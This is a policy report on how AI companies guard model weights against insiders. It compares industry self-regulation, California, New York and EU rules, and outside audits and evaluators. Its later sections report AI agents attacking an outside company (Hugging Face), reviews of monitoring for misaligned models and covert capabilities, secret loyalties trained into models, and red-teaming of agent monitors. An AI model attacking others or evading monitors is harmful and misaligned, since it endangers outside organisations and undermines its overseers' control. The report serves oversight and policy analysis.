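The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989 to repair its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association wrote six codes with more than 100 management practices and required all its members to adopt them.

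There was little to make members comply. According to King and Lenox, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes also set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper.

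King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US factories must report their emissions of many toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

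E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here *s* is the facility's size, based on its number of employees, and the other values on the right are estimated separately for each type of business and each year. A facility's score is its actual emissions minus E*, so a positive score means the facility is dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each company's facilities and measured how the average changed from year to year.

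The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than those that did not, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

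The record on accidents is better. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents, though the size of the reduction varies widely between estimates. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. An industry code may work best where companies already have their own reasons to follow it.

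Critics had long asked for outside checks, and the industry added them. In 2002 an industry representative announced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002), and from 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

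These studies suggest that outside certification does not guarantee that self-regulation will work, though they do not rule out a small benefit. The certifiers may have confirmed that a company had the right procedures without testing whether those procedures reduced pollution or accidents.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft, but it lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf and judge whether the company's designs comply. The FAA would need many more engineers to do all the work itself, and these employees know the aircraft well, but they also depend on Boeing for their careers.

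The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

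In 2016, one of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not investigate them properly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and the rules did not require it to. The company was under heavy pressure at the time to compete with a new Airbus model.

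The FAA was a weak check on Boeing. The committee found several cases in which FAA managers, at the company's request, overruled agency specialists who thought a Boeing design was potentially unsafe. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49% thought it would not address safety concerns.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman said, as quoted by Good Morning America. The crashes show how badly delegation can fail when the company is in a hurry and the regulator defers to it. They do not prove that it always fails, since aviation safety also improved greatly over two decades while delegation was in place.

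### Payment cards

The payment card industry regulates security through contracts. The major card networks introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004, and a council they founded has run it since 2006. The standard covers shops, payment processors and anyone else who handles card data. Of the four schemes, it most resembles insider access controls at an AI company. For example, a business must restrict card data to staff who need it, give every user a separate login and record who looks at the data.

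Large merchants generally hire an approved assessor, while small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. If a merchant breaks the rules, the card network can fine the merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant under their contract. The merchant may also have to pay for fraud and replacement cards after a breach, and in the worst case can no longer accept cards. Few shops could survive without card payments, so the networks have real power to enforce their rules without a law.

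Compliance is still patchy. Verizon, whose consultants assess merchants, checked companies between their formal assessments and reported that about 55% met the whole standard in 2016, but only about 28% did in 2019. Passing an assessment also doesn't guarantee safety. An assessor certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

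When a certified company suffers a breach, the card networks usually say it was not compliant at the time. This may be true, since a company can pass its assessment in September and switch off a control in October. But certification gives little warning of a theft if investigators withdraw the certificate only afterward. The merchant also chooses and pays the assessor, who may lose the merchant's business by being too strict.

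| Scheme | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | What a failing company faced | What the checks measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO, in addition to the NRC's rules | INPO and staff from other utilities; the NRC separately | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, NRC action | How well the plant ran |
| Responsible Care | The trade association | The company; outside certifiers as well from 2005 | Offers of help; expulsion in theory | Management practices |
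| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA | Boeing employees, supervised by the FAA | Refusal of certification, though FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing | Compliance with regulations |
| Payment cards | The card networks | Assessors hired by the merchant, or the merchant itself | Fines, costs after a breach, loss of card payments | Whether controls were in place at the time |

### When companies keep their promises

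Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on a large group of US industrial facilities to study which ones followed through after promising to regulate themselves. Because the facilities were all subject to the Clean Air Act, the study avoids some of the problems of comparing four very different industries.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a company can expect regular inspections without being threatened. A company that makes a promise only to escape a penalty has less reason to keep it once the threat has passed.

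Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through on their promises. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace traditional enforcement. If AI companies behave similarly, a regulator should rely least on promises from those with a history of ignoring security warnings. The comparison is limited, however, because air pollution is much easier to measure than the security of model weights.

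### Trusted staff at nuclear sites

INPO's good record is mainly in reactor safety. Nuclear sites have a worse record on insider threats, and that record matters more here. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, 2014) draws lessons from cases at nuclear sites and other heavily guarded organisations. Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

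Managers repeatedly assumed that serious insider threats existed only in other organisations. They relied too heavily on background checks and explained away warning signs in colleagues they knew. Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that staff follow security rules, that insiders won't work together, or that one strong control is enough.

In 1992, an engineer at Russia's Luch nuclear facility used his knowledge of the controls to steal about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took amounts small enough to pass as normal losses in the plant's accounts, and police caught him by chance. Linwei Ding similarly took files from Google in small uploads over a year. A company that looks only for one large transfer would miss thefts like these.

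Bunn and Sagan's lessons also weaken Anthropic's argument that ASL-3 did not have to protect against theft by staff with access to model weights because there were so few of them. Nuclear sites gave few people access to their most dangerous material, yet the known thieves were among those people or had their help. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the guide does not show how common such insiders are.

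### How AI companies compare

The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives a later list by Andrew King, who led the Responsible Care study, of what effective programmes tend to have in common. They have some outside power to discipline members, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum for changing the rules. They often use third parties to check compliance, and the later studies of certification suggest that these checks should measure results. INPO also benefited from having few members, all of whom stood to lose from one member's accident.

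AI companies meet the last condition fairly well. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, fewer than the 26 utilities in INPO, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. They have also begun to learn from each other's failures. For example, the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

AI companies are much worse placed to inspect one another than nuclear utilities were. Ellis explains that the utilities mostly served different regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and xAI has sued OpenAI over secrets allegedly taken by departing staff. An engineer on loan from a rival could learn a valuable training method simply by inspecting thoroughly. Peer inspection would create new insiders, which was much less of a problem for the utilities.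 Inspectors who worked permanently for an independent body would reduce this risk, but their access would need controls too.

Penalties are also weaker. AI companies do not appear to have a body like INPO that grades them, or a US agency that licenses their models as the NRC licenses reactors. They don't insure one another either, so a careless company doesn't raise its rivals' costs. Customers could copy the card networks and require security standards by contract, but no customer has as much power over an AI company as Visa has over a shop. Cloud providers and chip makers may come closer to having that power, since an AI company can't train a large model without them. But several of them invest in AI companies or build competing models.

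Even with some outside reviews, AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had, because the FAA wrote the rules and received the final application. Boeing's experience also suggests that when a few employees are given a duty to the public, they also need a way to reach the regulator that their managers can't block, and a regulator that will act on what they report.

Measuring results is the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. Regulators can count unplanned reactor shutdowns, factories can measure emissions, and banks often notice stolen cards because someone uses them. Stolen model weights may leave no such sign, so an outside body could easily end up certifying companies on their paperwork rather than their results, as may have happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

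The best substitute is to have specialists simulate a theft, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tested nuclear plants with mock attacks since 1991. After the September 11 attacks, it began testing each plant every three years instead of every eight.

Under changes the NRC approved in April, plants will take over the exercises from 2028 while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* calls the new exercises a "stage-managed event" with an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. The group has long criticised the industry, but its objection is sound because a plant that designs its own test can avoid the attack it is least able to stop. An AI company that hires its own testers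 can do the same.

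## What does the law require?

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on how AI companies protect model weights from their own staff. None of these rules limits how many people may copy the weights or sets how many must approve a copy. The two states mostly require a company to publish its own security rules and follow them. The EU's code of practice lists specific controls on insiders, and it is the only one of these rules under which a company would have to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

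| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Those posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Companies covered | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Any provider of such a model on the EU market |
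| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Internal" covers employees, and "modification" covers tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out. The law does not define "unreleased", but it presumably means weights the company has not published, which would include those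 of a model that customers can use but not download.

The duty is to describe security controls, so a company with weak controls can meet it by describing them accurately. But once the framework is public, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks it or makes a materially false statement about following it. For example, a company that falsely claims to screen contractors could now be fined.

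Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from removing staff with access to weights from the threats ASL-3 covers. It also gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague, because they can now be fined for breaking them.

The $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. An earlier version of the bill allowed a fine of $10 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

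Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and involves the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

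The last condition makes the definition fit human insiders poorly. The definition clearly covers an employee who gets help with a biological weapon, but it may not cover one who personally directs a model through a cyberattack, because a human is supervising the model throughout.

### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. This partly meets William Saunders's request for protection even when a company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter, except anyone accused in a report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing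 evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and finds a way to copy the weights may not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Other employees keep the state's general protection for reporting illegal conduct, but a security flaw is not necessarily illegal. The new protection also does not cover people who talk to journalists, as five people did to Reuters about OpenAI.

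### A theft that injures nobody

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of model weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The rest of the definition does not cover a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a model's actions caused it, and a model that an engineer has only copied has not acted yet. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. A separate rule gives companies 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent risk to life, but read literally, it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. A company that knows its best model has been stolen therefore does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt.

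According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, to address opponents' concerns. The whistleblower part of the law has a broader definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but that definition affects only which employees the law protects.

It makes some sense not to report every misconfigured account to an emergency office. But the theft of a full set of weights is rare and serious, and a warning would help officials most if it came before the thief had used the model.

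SB 53's supporters included unions, civil society groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the law as an attempt to put an expert group's recommendations into effect after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. The committee itself called it a "very light-touch approach", which is a fair description of how it deals with insiders.

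### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule on theft. The State Senate's original bill counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

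The amended New York bill, *S. 8828*, uses California's definition, including its injury condition. Hochul had a point about clarity, since the old wording would have required a company to judge how much a theft raised the risk. But the new wording doesn't cover the theft of a dangerous model until the theft has injured someone, while the old wording could have covered it sooner.

Most of the rest matches California, with a few differences:

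- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the security of unreleased weights.
- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, and it can start once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the new office's costs.
- The act has no whistleblower section.

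The office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to require companies to report thefts that have not yet injured anyone, though a company could argue that the legislature deliberately left such thefts out.

The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the act as another separate state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for one federal law. The extra burden for insider security looks modest, because a framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California.

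### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to give them adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

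Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders. The code's definition of insider threats covers senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and accidental leaks. A goal that left out staff with access to the weights, as ASL-3 does, would therefore seem to fall short of this requirement. Every signatory must also plan for outside attackers about as strong as those in RAND's SL3, but the code does not expressly require protection against states.

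It then lists measures, many of which also appear in RAND's report. Under these measures, the company keeps a register of every device that holds weights and gets an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change the weights, and reviews permissions at least every six months. It limits how many people can reach the weights without going through a secured interface. It also checks training data for tampering and periodically tests the integrity of its staff.

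A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice to the AI Office. The code sets no maximum number of people with access, so a company could choose 20 or 500. Its advantage over the American laws is that the AI Office receives the company's full security report, without the trade-secret redactions in public versions, so an official can ask why the company chose 500.

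That report is due by the time a model goes on the market, so it may come late or never for a model that stays inside the company. The code requires security throughout a model's life, but an explanatory passage in the AI Act exempts some models used purely for internal processes. The main legal uncertainty about the Act is how far it applies inside a company's laboratories.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. His criticism is only partly convincing when applied to insider controls, since it is hard to see how a company could protect weights adequately without controlling who copies them. The rule on reporting stolen weights does appear to go further than the Act, which defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights.

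### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission gained the power to investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines under these rules on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now also demand documents and access models to evaluate them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year. That is roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

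The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the first requests to 1 September and says more than 30 companies received them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026)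 reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The answer also matters for insider access, because the incidents happened in internal tests.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be poorly suited to a case of stolen weights, though, because the thief would still have a copy after paying customers lost access to the model.

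Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Checking insider controls takes particular expertise, because officials have to judge whether the permissions a company reports match those in its systems.

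### Federal action in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. It came closest to a security standard for weights with an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world, and to meet security conditions to store them in data centres abroad. The department announced the rule's withdrawal in May, two days before most of it was due to apply, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Even in force, the rule would have let companies decide how to guard weights that stayed in the United States.

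In 2026 the government issued an executive order on giving officials previews of new models, and in June it restricted Anthropic's Fable model. Officials can learn from a preview what a model does, but not which employees could copy it. Congress also has an "AI Kill Switch" bill before it, but while a switch can turn off a model on the company's own servers, it can't turn off a copy that an insider has stolen and put on someone else's.

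Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, could matter more. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September, and it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill allows fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Jordan Mills, so fines for a single violation could reach California's maximum in four days. Unlike a single payment, a daily fine also gives a company a reason to fix a weakness quickly.

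Members of Congress and President Trump have tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and the California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that the act does not apply where federal law overrides it.

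Companies reasonably object to following up to 50 different sets of state rules. A single federal law would solve this problem and could also require companies to report stolen model weights. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, companies would no longer have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks.

The US Federal Trade Commission has relied on its older consumer protection powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised a control it did not have could face a federal case as well as a Californian one. An inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law. According to Axios, Anthropic has said the investigation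 could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

### An engineer copies the weights

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model on 1 March 2027, and the company finds out on 1 April. The company is a large developer covered by both state laws, and it has signed the EU code. In the right-hand column, someone has also used the stolen model to injure a person, and the company learns of the injury on 1 April.

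| | Nobody has been hurt | The theft has led to an injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 April |
| New York | No report | Department of Financial Services, by 4 April |
| European Union | AI Office, by 6 April | AI Office, by 6 April |

If the injury case also involved an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would require the company to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

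Under the EU code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the removal of model weights. The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then update it at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A company that wanted to avoid reporting the theft to Brussels could make three arguments. The first is that the engineer may have had permission to read the weights, and the code defines the removal of weights as access or transfer by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". This argument is weak, because permission to use the weights at work does not include taking them home. A better argument is that the AI Act does not cover a model kept for purely internal use. A company that had not signed the code could also argue that a theft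 without harm is not a serious incident under the Act.

Neither state law requires the company to tell the FBI, so a report like the one OpenAI made about its engineer would be voluntary. Securities law may require a listed company to tell investors about a theft important enough to affect its business.

The company could still face a penalty in the United States if the theft showed that it had broken its own framework. If it had promised to monitor the weights continuously and nobody had looked at the logs for a month, either state's attorney general could sue. But the attorney general would first have to hear about the theft, and neither state's law would require the company to report it. An employee who knew about the theft might report it, if they were willing to take the risk.

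All of these reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. A company that took a year to notice the copying would have as many days to report it as one that noticed overnight, and a company with poor logs might never detect the copying, so its deadline would never start.

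## Can outsiders check a company's security?

Regulators and customers mostly learn about an AI company's insider controls from the company itself. Outside checks exist, and AI companies accepted more of them in 2026, but they cover either ordinary business security or the behaviour of AI models. No published check appears to have tested whether an engineer at a leading company could take a model's weights.

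### Certificates and hired hackers

Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise two common kinds of assurance to business customers, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited auditor certifies that the company has identified its risks and runs a working system of controls, and returns for a shorter check in each year of the three-year certificate. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

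These audits are best at catching neglect. If a company says that managers review permissions every quarter, a SOC 2 auditor asks for the records and examines a sample. The auditor would probably notice if nobody had held a review since the spring, or if people who had left still had working accounts.

However, the company decides much of what the auditor looks at. Under ISO 27001, it defines which parts of the business the certificate covers and justifies which controls it applies. Under SOC 2, it writes the description of the system. A certificate for a chatbot does not have to cover the machines researchers use to train the next model. Neither scheme limits how many people may copy a model's weights, so a company could let 400 people do so and still pass if it reviewed the list on schedule.

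In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and explain how they did it. This can reveal the kind of flaw that William Saunders described at OpenAI, which a review of permissions would miss. But a test that starts from the open internet mainly measures the defences against strangers. To test its defences against insiders, the company has to give the testers an ordinary engineer's laptop and account and ask them to try to steal the model weights. Anthropic planned simulated insider attacks in 2024 but does not appear to have published any results.

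Testers can show that there is a way past the company's controls, but if they fail, the company learns only that this team did not find one in the time it had. The company also chooses the testers, sets their rules and usually keeps the report private.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of a report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions to the public version are reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

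Anthropic must hold such a review only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders or the trust decide whether this is so, although the trust can request a review at any time. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the checker could find that a report was late without assessing whether the controls it describes work.

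METR, the non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of these reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part of the August report on models that might pursue harmful goals. The reviewers worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

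The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside review, because a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view.

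The review covers human insiders in much less detail. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has about nine pages on whether models have strong covert capabilities. The same section has less than a page each on the security of weights and on "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would include a secret loyalty that an employee trained into a model.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*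 (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see. That is better than having only the company's judgement, and the reviews can have practical effects. Early in 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage. Anthropic then sent it a revised version, which METR also reviewed. Gathering records for METR also led Anthropic to discover its fourth incident.

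### Six days at OpenAI

The best-known outside inquiry of 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for a total of six days, partly to fill gaps the team had pointed out in the data.

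METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its three-person team received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many to read, so it relied heavily on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse them. METR's report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

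OpenAI restricted the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and could redact any information that was not public. It also excluded its own investigation and its planned repairs. These exclusions matter more for insider controls than the shortness of the visits. An OpenAI team had seen a warning sign in late May, before the period began. The investigators were there to explain the agents' behaviour, so they did not examine who had approved the test or why managers had let testing continue.

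Lawmakers objected to these terms. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He had asked for the logs but had not received them. He also wanted to know who had classified the models' dangerous capabilities and whether the required safeguards had been in place before the test.

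Relying on The New York Times, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only one week. METR gives the formal period as 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from the last seven, so his complaint about the one-week limit is fair in substance. Blumenthal also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, that other researchers had since found on an abandoned German website without needing an invitation from OpenAI.

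To its credit, OpenAI admitted the investigators voluntarily, and METR praised it for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It knew that its report might discourage others from inviting investigators, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its disclosure shows how voluntary access can soften a report even when everyone acts in good faith.

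According to its technical report, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October 2026 after a separate exercise, reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal AI agents.

### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic has since tried a more lasting arrangement. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without the company's veto. They have company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

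Altman promised the same level of access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars its staff's relatives, partners and housemates from being reviewers, but not their friends.

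Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check, since an evaluator with friends at a company can still report that nobody there reads the logs. But the criticism of the bank comparison is right, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. At Anthropic, these could include the goal of logging all critical development work by January 2027. The evaluators could check whether the logging covers the people who handle model weights, and whether an executive can turn it off. If they published their findings, outsiders would learn more about Anthropic's controls on its staff than they have from any review so far.

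### What employees can tell outsiders

Employees are often the only people who know that a published account is wrong. Anthropic relies on this to some extent, because it expects the employees who see its complete risk reports to object if the public version omits too much. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can report them to someone other than the officer in charge of it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

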